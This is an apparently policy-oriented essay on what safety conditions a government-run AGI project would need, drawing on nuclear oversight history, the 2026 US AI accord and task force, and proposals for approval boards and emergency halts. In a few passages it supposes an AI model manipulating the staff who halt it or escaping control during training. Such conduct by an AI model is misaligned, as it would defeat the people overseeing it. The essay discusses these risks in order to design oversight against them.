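# Safety Conditions for a State AGI Project

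## What a state AGI project would be and what conditions on it could do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Private American companies lead the attempt to build it. In a state AGI project, a government would own, direct or control the program to build AGI, whether in its own laboratories or through companies it commands. Some people want such a project because they fear losing a race with China, and others because they distrust the companies. A smaller group worries mainly about the technology itself. They think a government might start a project whatever they advise, and they have begun to work out what rules the project should have to follow.

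A condition is a rule that a state AGI project must satisfy before a government sets it up, funds it or lets it continue. For example, a condition might require an independent board to approve each large training run before it starts. Conditions can force a project to stop at agreed points, get information to people who would otherwise never see it, and limit what leaders may do with the finished system. They cannot make the underlying science succeed. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system do what its developers intend, a condition can at most keep the project from going ahead.

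A government project needs safety conditions more than a company's does. A company that builds something dangerous faces a regulator and courts, and can lose its customers, whereas a government can classify the work, exempt itself from its own rules and dismiss officials who complain. Anyone who wants checks on a state project therefore has to create most of them in advance.

### Forms of state control

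A state AGI project is easiest to picture as a government laboratory. The state owns the computers, and the legislature approves funding each year, which gives it a regular chance to attach conditions. The American nuclear weapons laboratories come close to this model, although contractors run them day to day.

Alternatively, a government could merge the leading developers into one company, or pick one, and govern it by contract. The contract would then contain the conditions, and enforcement would depend on the agency that signed it. The project's form also determines which existing laws apply to it. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a defense contract could put the work under the Defense Department's inspector general, an auditor inside the department. Whistleblowers on the contractor's staff would rely for protection on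 a 2013 defense act, and it is doubtful that the act covers AI dangers.

A government could also leave the companies private and separate and direct them by compulsory orders. In the United States the likely instrument is the Defense Production Act, under which the president can make firms accept contracts that national defense requires and can control the distribution of essential supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the government could take up the computing power needed for frontier training (the training of the most capable models) and so in effect ban it everywhere else, with no change of ownership. She adds that the legal feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. This route could begin without a new statute, so Congress might have no natural opportunity to make demands at the start.

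Government shareholding is a looser case. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) separates "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) from "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. A small stake that brings in dividends would not make a company's work a state AGI project, but a stake large enough to choose the board probably would.

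### The 2024 recommendation

The current debate dates from 19 November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. The first of its 32 recommendations, as MeriTalk reported, was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". That last phrase sets a higher bar than most definitions, so a condition that applied only "when AGI arrives" would take effect at very different times depending on whose definition the drafters used.

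The Commission's version of a Manhattan Project would give leading AI, cloud and data-center companies multiyear contracts and top Pentagon priority for the supplies they needed, rather than create a new government laboratory like Los Alamos. The proposal attached no safety conditions. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and described a broad bipartisan wish to outcompete China, with neither the administration nor Congress intending to regulate the AI industry much. Congress has not created the program.

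Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. Her warning also applies to people who design safety conditions for a state AGI project. They borrow heavily from nuclear regulation, and they have to show that each borrowed rule suits software.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No public report shows any government running a state AGI project. This is fairly good evidence that Washington has no such project, because reporters and rival officials watch AI policy closely there. It is weaker evidence about China or the Gulf states, and little evidence about classified programs anywhere. The United States does have arrangements that stop short of state control.

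The Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest in form to a state AGI project. It directs the Energy Department to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI-assisted research. Its stated purpose is to speed up science, and its goals do not include building AGI. But the laboratories already have secure sites, large computers and staff with security clearances, which a government could use for an AGI laboratory of its own.

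A second arrangement is early access to frontier models. A recent executive order, apparently Executive Order 14409, gives at least some parts of the government privileged use of these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Forethought is a research group that studies the risks of advanced AI, including seizures of power. Early access lets officials examine and use a finished model first, but it does not by itself give them control over how a company trains the next one.

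In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) accepted voluntary commitments on internal controls and outside audits. The details are still being worked out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the milestones that the White House announced on 3 December. By the end of 2026, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

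Five days after the signing, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. That period began when the charter was adopted on 15 October, according to Ashley Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), so the report is due around 12 February 2027. At its first meeting, the force also asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

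The force is not an early-stage AGI project. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not work as a research laboratory, and Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports, in its account of the charter, that officials expect industry to remain the main manager of risk. The charter does allow the administration to extend the work or hand it to a government agency, so a permanent body could grow out of it. The force has taken a sterner tone on incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it told AI companies to report them and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

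Official policy for now leans away from state control. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* reports that Trump has rejected calls for new regulation and prioritized staying ahead of China. But Clayton's view that "the risk of not being first is high" could become an argument for a state project if officials came to believe that the companies were losing.

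An executive order of 29 September made "Super Intelligence" the US executive branch's required term for all artificial intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. A US government rule on "Super Intelligence" may therefore cover an ordinary chatbot, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability.

### The argument over government control

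The case for nationalization came back in the autumn of 2026, this time from the left. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He wants the state to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without compensation. Anthropic researchers speak publicly of a serious chance of human extinction, but he argues that the public cannot tell whether the danger is real or a fraud, because the companies have stock offerings to promote and outsiders cannot see inside the laboratories. He also objects to the thresholds in a bill that Anthropic supports, under which, he says, regulators would step in only above 50 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage. He sees control of AI as a question of sovereignty and thinks private firms should not hold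 this kind of power. The plan is legally shaky, since the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. A harder problem is that Ackerman worries AI is becoming embedded in the security state, and nationalization would give that same state the whole technology. Without conditions, nationalization could make the danger he describes worse.

At the other end of the debate, Thierer rejected government control in any form in a June 2026 piece for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He opposed both Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the large AI companies and the federal shares or profit-sharing that administration officials had reportedly discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that constant competition in markets shows which ideas work, and that state ownership replaces this process with politics because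 officials have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches go ahead. He also sees dangers to free speech and national competitiveness, and he thinks broad taxes and generally applicable regulation can deal with the real problems.

This is a good argument against public ownership as a way to share wealth. It is less convincing on catastrophic risk, because competition may be part of the problem. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious rival was outpacing it. A single project could set one threshold for stopping and hold to it without worrying about a domestic competitor. The two sides disagree about whether it is more likely that several companies will cut corners to keep up with each other or that one government will make a mistake nobody else can correct. A project racing a foreign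 rival could suffer from both failures.

Neither answer removes the need for conditions. Someone who agrees with Thierer can still want them drafted, in case he loses the argument.

### Who has proposed conditions

The most detailed set comes from Hastings-Woodhouse, who wrote her paper on the Pivotal Fellowship, a research program. She drew on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, and she takes no position on whether centralizing AGI development is likely or wise. Her project would have to keep testing whether the problem of controlling systems smarter than people is soluble in time, and stay willing to give up the race if it is not. She proposes seven safety features:

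1. Information escalation. Technical staff report at regular intervals, whenever computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous capability. Protected channels carry emergencies and dissent.
2. Pause protocols. The project sets risk thresholds at which work must halt, and both technical staff and leaders can call an emergency stop. To pass fixed checkpoints, teams must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
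3. Board oversight. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves or refuses key steps such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions.
4. Audit and risk monitoring. Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, while a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
5. A geopolitics division. It tracks rival states' progress and plans for crises, including military threats, theft of a model and a power grab inside the project.
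6. A verification project. It develops ways to check that states are keeping to a future agreement on limiting AI, for instance through controls built into chips.
7. An automated research plan. The board limits how much authority AI systems get when they speed up AI research, and the project plans how to use them for safety work.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project should go past a checkpoint only with a positive argument for safety. She also thinks that nobody may be able to make a watertight safety argument for very advanced models by the time developers can train them. If she is right about both, the project will probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A government that accepted the seven features while expecting to race at full speed would have misunderstood them.

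She acknowledges that methods for testing models are immature and that experts' forecasts of AI catastrophe vary enormously. The largest omission is the danger that a state project would concentrate power, which she puts beyond the scope of her paper while saying that it deserves serious attention. Her proposed features address this danger only marginally. The geopolitics division would plan for a power grab, and the board would rule on technical safety but leave strategy to others.

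Forethought argues that governments have always needed people to carry out orders, and people sometimes refuse. In South Korea in 2024, several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. AI systems that replace officials and soldiers could remove that check. Alignment, the work of making AI do what its developers or users intend, does not solve this problem, because a perfectly loyal system that obeys someone staging a coup would be catastrophic.

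Forethought therefore wants somebody to write a plan for a "coup-proof" government project in advance, because a government would probably design such a project in a crisis, when people use whatever plan already exists. The plan would spread power among several parties. Forethought's suggestions include governance boards with multiple stakeholders, oversight that works under classification, mandatory outside audits, an expiry date, and guarantees of access so that no single company ends up controlling the technology. Someone still has to develop these suggestions into a full plan. The stakeholder boards also conflict with Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal in one respect. She wants board members who know enough to judge a safety case, while a stakeholder board would give people seats because of whom they represent. A real project would need some way to get both expertise and representation.

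### Four tests for a condition

Proposals like these are hard to compare. It helps to ask who can refuse, what happens if nobody acts, who would discover a breach, and how hard the rule is to undo.

Suppose a school wants to take a class to a lake and asks for parents' permission. The parents can refuse, and they have a reason to use that power. If the school requires a signed slip, a child whose parent forgets to answer stays behind. This is an approval rule, under which nothing happens until someone says yes. If the school takes every child whose parents have not objected, the same child goes. This is a veto rule, under which things go ahead until someone says no. The two rules protect busy or badly informed parents very differently.

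Next, suppose a teacher takes a child along without a permission slip. The parents will find out that evening, when the child comes home with wet shoes. If only the teacher could ever know, the rule would depend on the teacher's honesty. Finally, if the head can drop the slips with one email, they will last only until they become inconvenient. If a law requires them, dropping them takes a public decision by people outside the school.

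The White House accord does poorly on these tests, even as a set of rules for private companies. The December milestones give nobody outside a company the power to refuse a training run or a release, and the accord provides no legal penalty for missing a date. An external auditor might discover a breach, which is a gain over self-reporting, but the company hires the auditor. The accord is also voluntary, so a signatory can end its commitments by leaving.

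Hastings-Woodhouse's board would do better on most of the tests. It could refuse to let the project pass a checkpoint, and the project would also have to stop there if the board didn't vote. Congress would have to change the law to take that power away. The board would have more trouble with the third test, because it would rely on staff inside a secret program to tell it what the models can do.

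## How governments have regulated the safety of their own nuclear programs

A board with the power to block steps in a state AGI project would be new. But governments have long run dangerous and secret nuclear programs, and they have tried several kinds of safety regulator on them, with very different results.

### One agency as promoter and regulator

In 1946 Congress transferred the American atomic program from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission, which was led by civilian commissioners. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also made the commission responsible for encouraging private nuclear power and for licensing private reactors for safety.

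These jobs came into conflict within two years. A group of utilities wanted to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was not yet enough evidence that the reactor would be safe at that site. The commission granted the construction permit anyway and at first kept the report from the public. In 1957 Congress made the committee permanent by law and required the commission to publish the committee's reports on license applications. Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, but no one was injured.

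By the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission was losing public arguments about whether emergency cooling systems would work, and some of its own scientists were among the critics. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split up the commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors, and the weapons plants went to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

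### The weapons plants regulate themselves

Congress had separated regulation from promotion only for civilian nuclear power. At the weapons plants, the department that had to deliver warheads on time also wrote and enforced the safety rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the government shielded this work from outside oversight to maximize production, and workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm.

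The public learned about much of this decades late. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for bombs. In 1986, under pressure from local people, the Department of Energy released thousands of pages of old records showing that Hanford had sent large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air in the 1940s and 1950s. Rocky Flats, near Denver, shaped plutonium into bomb cores. Federal agents raided it in June 1989, and the contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

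Ordinary environmental law provided part of the remedy. In 1984 a federal court held that hazardous waste law applied to the Department of Energy's Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, which gave state governments a way to regulate such sites. At Hanford, the department, Washington State and the Environmental Protection Agency have agreed on legally binding cleanup standards and deadlines. Local groups also used to choose their own representatives on Hanford's citizens' advisory board. The department recently ended that arrangement on its own authority, and the White House will now pick the members, according to Cary's *'Highly disrespectful.' White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford*. The department could not change the cleanup agreement on its own, because the regulators would have to consent.

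### A board that can only advise

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1989 to address the safety of the weapons work itself. The board has five seats, filled by civilians whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Each member must be a respected expert in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

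*Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, describes the board's oversight of the Energy Department's defense nuclear facilities. The board monitors about 100 facilities at 10 sites with a staff of about 110. It keeps inspectors at five of the sites and publishes their weekly observations. It cannot write regulations or impose penalties. It acts mainly through formal recommendations, which it must publish for comment. The energy secretary must answer them in writing but may reject them. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, its recommendation goes to the president, who decides whether to accept it. The law also requires the department to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary.

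The Safety Board fails the first of the four tests because it has no power to refuse anything. A plant keeps running while the Safety Board writes to the secretary and the secretary considers a reply. The board is strongest on the third test, because it gives Congress and the public an expert account of conditions inside secret plants, provided the department lets the board's staff in.

For a long time the department took the Safety Board's advice. An older profile, AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, states that the department had never formally rejected a recommendation. The first one it rejected was a 2019 recommendation about buildings at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. The Safety Board feared that an accident such as a fire after an earthquake could give nearby workers a significant dose of radiation.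 After the rejection, the Safety Board asked for yearly progress reports, and the department missed the one due in April 2026.

A high acceptance rate is hard to interpret. The experts may have been persuasive, or they may have learned to recommend what the department would accept. Acceptance also doesn't guarantee action. For the recommendations still open, the department had delivered none of the promised steps that were due by mid-2026.

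Boards can also fail because of internal conflict. GAO reports that two reviews in 2018 found a divisive and dysfunctional relationship among the members, which had damaged morale and led outsiders to doubt whether the agency could do its job.

### Losing access and losing members

In May 2018 the department adopted Order 140.1, a new policy on its dealings with the Safety Board. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the Safety Board's staff testified at a hearing that August that they had had trouble getting information since then, including documents about safety problems at the Los Alamos plutonium facility. Department officials denied that their approach to safety was changing. Congress sided with the Safety Board and amended the law. The secretary can now refuse access only to an individual who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the access for their duties. The two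 agencies later signed a memorandum on how this would work.

The same defense act that strengthened access also stopped members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms ended, which made vacancies more dangerous. The Safety Board needs three members for a quorum, and it lost its quorum in October 2023 and again early in 2025. The law let the two remaining members act as a quorum for one year, according to the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability (2025), a network of campaign groups. One of them left when his term ended in October 2025, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). GAO had warned that after a year without three members the agency could in effect offer "only nonbinding advice", according to The Spokesman-Review. The Arms Control Association blames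 the White House for not nominating enough members.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reported no denials of access for the first half of 2025. On 10 March 2026, two senior Energy Department officials sent staff a memorandum asserting that the secretary may deny access when he judges that a matter lies outside the Safety Board's jurisdiction. In an April letter to the secretary, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) objected that the law leaves that judgment to the Safety Board. It added that some career officials had cited its lack of a quorum as a reason not to answer requests.

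In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that its access problems were "the most significant in its history". It listed eight explicit denials of access in six months. Officials had shut its staff out of a regular safety call between weapons sites and out of planning meetings for experiments with nuclear material in Nevada. They had also withheld the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from basic safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. The Board had to abandon a review of the electrical testers that Pantex workers use on nuclear explosives, where a stray current could be very dangerous. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on the missing Nevada records.

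The department explained the denials by saying that some documents were internal or were drafts of undecided policy, and that some meetings mostly concerned facilities outside the Safety Board's remit. The denials came while the department was raising production and rewriting its rules, though they do not prove that any plant has become less safe. In August the department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four, according to a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published on 20 November. It presents this as a move from checking procedures to judging results. The senators asked the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors had drafted the changes.

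The law favored the Safety Board throughout, and Congress had already strengthened that law once. The Board still lost access, because the department faces little consequence for refusing beyond an unfavorable report to Congress.

### A commission that can refuse a license

A company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build or run a commercial reactor, and the commission can order a licensed reactor to shut down. Its staff also have a formal procedure for recording disagreement. Most operators are private, but the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, needs licenses too. In 1985 the Authority shut down all its reactors because of safety problems, and it needed the commission's agreement to restart them. One of them, Browns Ferry 1, did not run again until 2007. A federal regulator can therefore hold up a federal operator for years, at least when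 the operator is a power company.

Officials considered extending this kind of regulation to the weapons complex. In 1995, an advisory committee recommended outside regulation of the Energy Department's nuclear sites. The department at first favored giving the job to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission but dropped the idea in 1999.

The commission has kept its licensing power, but its people and rules are changing. President Trump ordered an overhaul in May 2025 and dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, the next month. The overhaul covers 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). In November the commission moved to narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had doubted Fermi 1. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member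 Minimum* (2026), the committee would lose its role in license renewals and its right to a reply within 90 days when it recommends a new rule. The commission says the change will focus expert attention on new and important safety questions, and the committee's chairman spoke well of it.

### Naval Reactors

No outside regulator has power over the Navy's reactors either, yet their safety record is excellent. Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department, designs the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, trains the crews, and sets and enforces its own safety rules. Admiral Hyman Rickover built the office in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. A presidential order that year, which Congress later wrote into law, gave his successors eight-year terms. By the program's own count, it has operated reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor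 accident. The most serious event counting against this record is the loss of the submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe had probably failed and an automatic reactor shutdown had then left the crew without the power to surface.

Supporters of an internal safety office for a state AGI project can point to this case. The director knows the technology, stays longer than most presidents, and can reject a design or an officer. But the Navy also had unusually good reasons to listen to the director. Its crews sleep close to the reactors, and one serious accident in a foreign harbor could close ports to the whole nuclear fleet. The designs also change slowly, and engineers can test them on land first. An AGI project would change its systems every few months, and its leaders might see no harm from a bad decision until very late. An internal office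 there would have the same formal powers but work under much less favorable conditions.

### Britain and France

Britain's military nuclear program has two safety regulators, one outside the Ministry of Defence and one inside it. The outside regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, is a statutory body that has licensed the warhead sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield since 1997 and can stop unsafe work there. Its license covers safety at the site, while the ministry controls warhead design. The inside regulator, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, oversees the weapons program, the submarines' reactors, and bases that the state runs directly. In the late 2010s the ministry stopped publishing this regulator's annual reports, citing national security.

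In France, an independent authority regulates civilian nuclear plants but not defense sites. A delegate for defense nuclear safety examines safety files and inspects the secret sites and naval reactors. The delegate is separate from the operators but answers to ministers, including the defense minister, and ministers still grant the main authorizations.

The British arrangement is the more useful one for a state AGI project because inspectors with security clearances have worked at Aldermaston for almost thirty years, which weakens the claim that secrecy rules out an outside regulator. It also shows a likely compromise, in which the outside body regulates the site and only the government oversees the product. For AGI, that would leave most of the danger outside the regulator's authority, since the worry is mainly about what the model can do.

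### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Removal protection legally limits the president's power to dismiss an official, usually to cases of misconduct or neglect. By statute, a president could remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The White House gave no such reason for dismissing Hanson.

Those words also protected members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two of whom Trump dismissed in March 2025 because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the protection violates the separation of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who can answer to voters for its use only if he can dismiss those who exercise it for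 him. The Court had upheld the same protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*. It now overruled what remained of that case, except for a remark that an agency which exercises no executive power may fall outside the rule. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, called the result a "license to act in defiance of those very laws" that a president must carry out, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported.

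The ruling concerned the FTC, but the law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) interprets it as letting the president remove the heads of many other independent agencies at will. These very likely include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which writes binding rules, enforces them and decides individual cases, the activities the Court treated as executive in the FTC's case. The Court did not settle whether the ruling applies to the Federal Reserve and certain specialized courts. It is also unclear how far down the ranks the ruling extends, and WHYY's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* gives nuclear weapons specialists as one example of employees whose status is uncertain.

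This makes it hard to design a safety authority that is both powerful and independent. A body that only studies and advises, as the Safety Board does, can more plausibly claim to exercise no executive power, so Congress might still be able to protect its members. A board that could forbid a training run, such as the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, would almost certainly exercise executive power, and the president could dismiss its members for refusing permission. The law would still require the board's approval, so a president who wanted a different answer would have to find new members. The Senate might have to confirm them, which would take time and attract attention.

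### When a regulator has had real power

The regulators that changed what operators did had legal power: either the work was illegal without their agreement, or they could take the operator to court. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has this power over reactors, Britain's licensing body has it over warhead sites, and state governments gained some of it through environmental law. Regulators that could only advise relied on operators' goodwill for their influence, and the Safety Board's last two years show that goodwill can disappear quickly. Naval Reactors is an exception, but there the regulator was also in charge of the operators.

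Even the stronger oversight bodies have seldom faced the hardest case, a weapons program that a president urgently wants. Plutonium work at Rocky Flats stopped in 1989 and never resumed, but the Cold War was ending and the government soon needed far fewer new warheads, so the shutdown is weak evidence that safety can override urgent production. During the arms race, production usually took priority over safety. A state AGI project whose leaders believed they were in a race would face conditions more like those of the 1950s than those of 1989.

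Some critics would reject the comparison between nuclear programs and AGI. Gibbons cites two experts who observe that nuclear weapons have nothing comparable to the public release of a technology that anyone can use and improve. Inspecting sites would also catch less in an AGI project, because bomb material is scarce and the plants that make it are hard to hide, while a thief could copy a trained model's files and run them elsewhere. Engineers can calculate how much plutonium in one container would start a chain reaction, and an inspector can check the container against that figure, but nobody can calculate the point at which a model escapes control. An AGI regulator would therefore decide on much weaker evidence, and its approval might reassure people more than it should.

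These are good reasons not to copy nuclear safety standards, but they have less bearing on how governments behave, which is most of what can be learned from the nuclear record. The Energy Department withheld reports from its overseers when it was under pressure to produce, and it would have had the same motive if its plants had made software. Gibbons herself finds the nuclear comparison helpful on one point, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. She likens the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, to the company heads who decide when to release a model. A state AGI project would move those release decisions toward the president, making the comparison closer.

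The weak evidence is also a reason to prefer an approval rule to a veto rule. A regulator with only a veto would have to show that a system is dangerous, which may be impossible with current methods.

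## A safety authority that can stop training and deployment

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board would work under an approval rule. Her paper gives the fullest account of how such a rule would operate day to day.

### From a report to a vote

The process starts with the technical teams, because they will usually learn of a danger first. They might report to the board and other overseers every quarter, and would report again whenever the project increased a model's "effective compute", which counts both computing power and gains from better algorithms, by a set factor. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025, OpenAI's safety policy called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, the doubling rule would produce six reports and the sixfold rule two.

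She wants the threshold for reporting dangerous abilities to be well below the threshold for halting, so that the board has time to think. For example, if the project must halt when a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon from start to finish, a report might be due when the model can reliably help with one difficult step.

Reports only inform the board. It would use its power at four checkpoints in the life of each major model:

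1. Before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model picks up general abilities from huge amounts of data.
2. After pre-training and before post-training, in which developers shape the model's behavior and add skills and safety features.
3. Before the project uses the model internally, for example to speed up its own research. The board could allow some uses and refuse others.
4. Before the model gets any new permission, such as access to more systems, data or computing power.

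Public release is missing from this list because a model can do serious damage before anyone outside the project has used it. Staff could misuse it, a spy could steal it, or it could escape control during training. It is also safer for the board to refuse before pre-training than afterwards, because the model is then never created and there are no trained files on the project's computers for someone to steal.

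At each checkpoint, the team would have to submit a safety case and an emergency plan for dangers that appeared after internal use began. The idea comes from other hazardous industries. Designers of American nuclear reactors, for example, must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The board would set similar limits for AI, and it could tolerate less risk of an irreversible loss of control than of other harms. A team that could not make a convincing case would have to stop at that checkpoint, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

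Passing a checkpoint would take a supermajority, while a simple majority could settle reversible matters such as a new testing method. If the board had five members and a supermajority meant two-thirds, four would have to agree, so any two could hold up the project. The choice of members therefore matters a lot, and it is unclear who is qualified. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She would recruit from the small independent groups that test models for a living.

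She admits that the board's technical judgments can't be sharply separated from strategy, because members who fear a rival is catching up may accept more risk without noticing.

### Emergency halts

Checkpoints don't help when something goes wrong between them. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore let any member of the technical staff, however junior, halt a training run at once. Carrying out the halt would take only one other person, a senior colleague on duty for that purpose. This duty officer would have no contact with the model during the shift, in case it had become good at manipulating people. Within about an hour, the staff member would have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, the board and a senior government official would hear of it a few hours later. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people, and the board would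 make the final decision on whether to resume.

She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord that stops the production line. The comparison is fair in terms of wasted resources. Developers routinely save a model partway through training, so a false alarm would waste little more than some computer time. But a saboteur could abuse the power, so she also considers a weaker version in which staff could only request a halt and the risk team would have to answer quickly. She prefers the stronger version for the most cautious project, because nobody can rule out a danger that develops within hours.

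She does not discuss what happens to a halt if senior people fail to respond. At a checkpoint, the model stays where it is until they do. But if a halt needs their agreement to continue, it could end without it. An engineer who stopped a run late on a holiday might find it running again by morning because nobody had answered the phone. The rule should say that a halt continues until the board has met. Whether an engineer would dare to use the power depends on how well the law protects staff afterwards.

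The president could also order a halt, for instance if a rival state threatened war over the project. The order would go through the same duty officer because the data centers would, for security, have no connection to outside networks. The president could act alone to stop training, but the team would need to bring a safety case to the board before training resumed. A president who can dismiss board members could get around this requirement indirectly.

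### When the board cannot vote

The difference between an approval rule and a veto rule is clearest when the board stops working.

Suppose a state AGI project has a five-member board with a quorum of three. Idle computers cost the project $40 million a week, and a model comes up for review every eight weeks. Three members leave in quick succession, the third on the day the next model is ready for review. The president takes 40 weeks to fill the seats.

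Under an approval rule, the two remaining members cannot hold a valid vote, so the project has to hold the model back. Over 40 weeks the delay would cost $1.6 billion, while intelligence officials report that a rival is catching up. The project's leaders are unlikely to wait that long. After a month or two they ask the president for a waiver, which suspends the rule on grounds of national security. He has a good excuse to grant it because nobody has found anything wrong with the model, and granting it makes the next waiver easier to ask for.

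Under a veto rule, the project may go ahead unless the board objects within 30 days. Two members cannot object for the board, so training starts on day 31. Five reviews fall due in the 40 weeks, and all five deadlines pass without anyone reading the safety case for the board. No computers stand idle and nobody needs a waiver, so people outside the project have no particular reason to notice.

The approval rule also gives the project's leaders a reason to want the president to fill the empty seats quickly, though perhaps with compliant people, whereas under the veto rule they are better off if the seats stay empty.

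The case for an approval rule still holds, provided the law makes vacancies rarer and less costly.

The law could let members serve until their successors arrive, or have the Senate confirm substitutes in advance. Small training runs and safety research could continue without a quorum, since Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to concentrate on the project's largest model. These changes would not help if a full board reviewed and rejected a model. The project would then have the same reason to ask the president for a waiver, and the waiver's terms would determine whether it could proceed.

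A bill in Congress combines the two rules. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make private developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This is a sensible protection for a private company, which officials might otherwise delay indefinitely, but in a state project it would let the government approve its own model by missing the deadline.

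### The burden of proof under schedule pressure

An organization can also turn an approval rule into a veto rule without rewriting it. NASA did this with the space shuttle *Columbia*. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's left wing. Foam had come loose on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had begun treating it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but managers cancelled the request. *Columbia* broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

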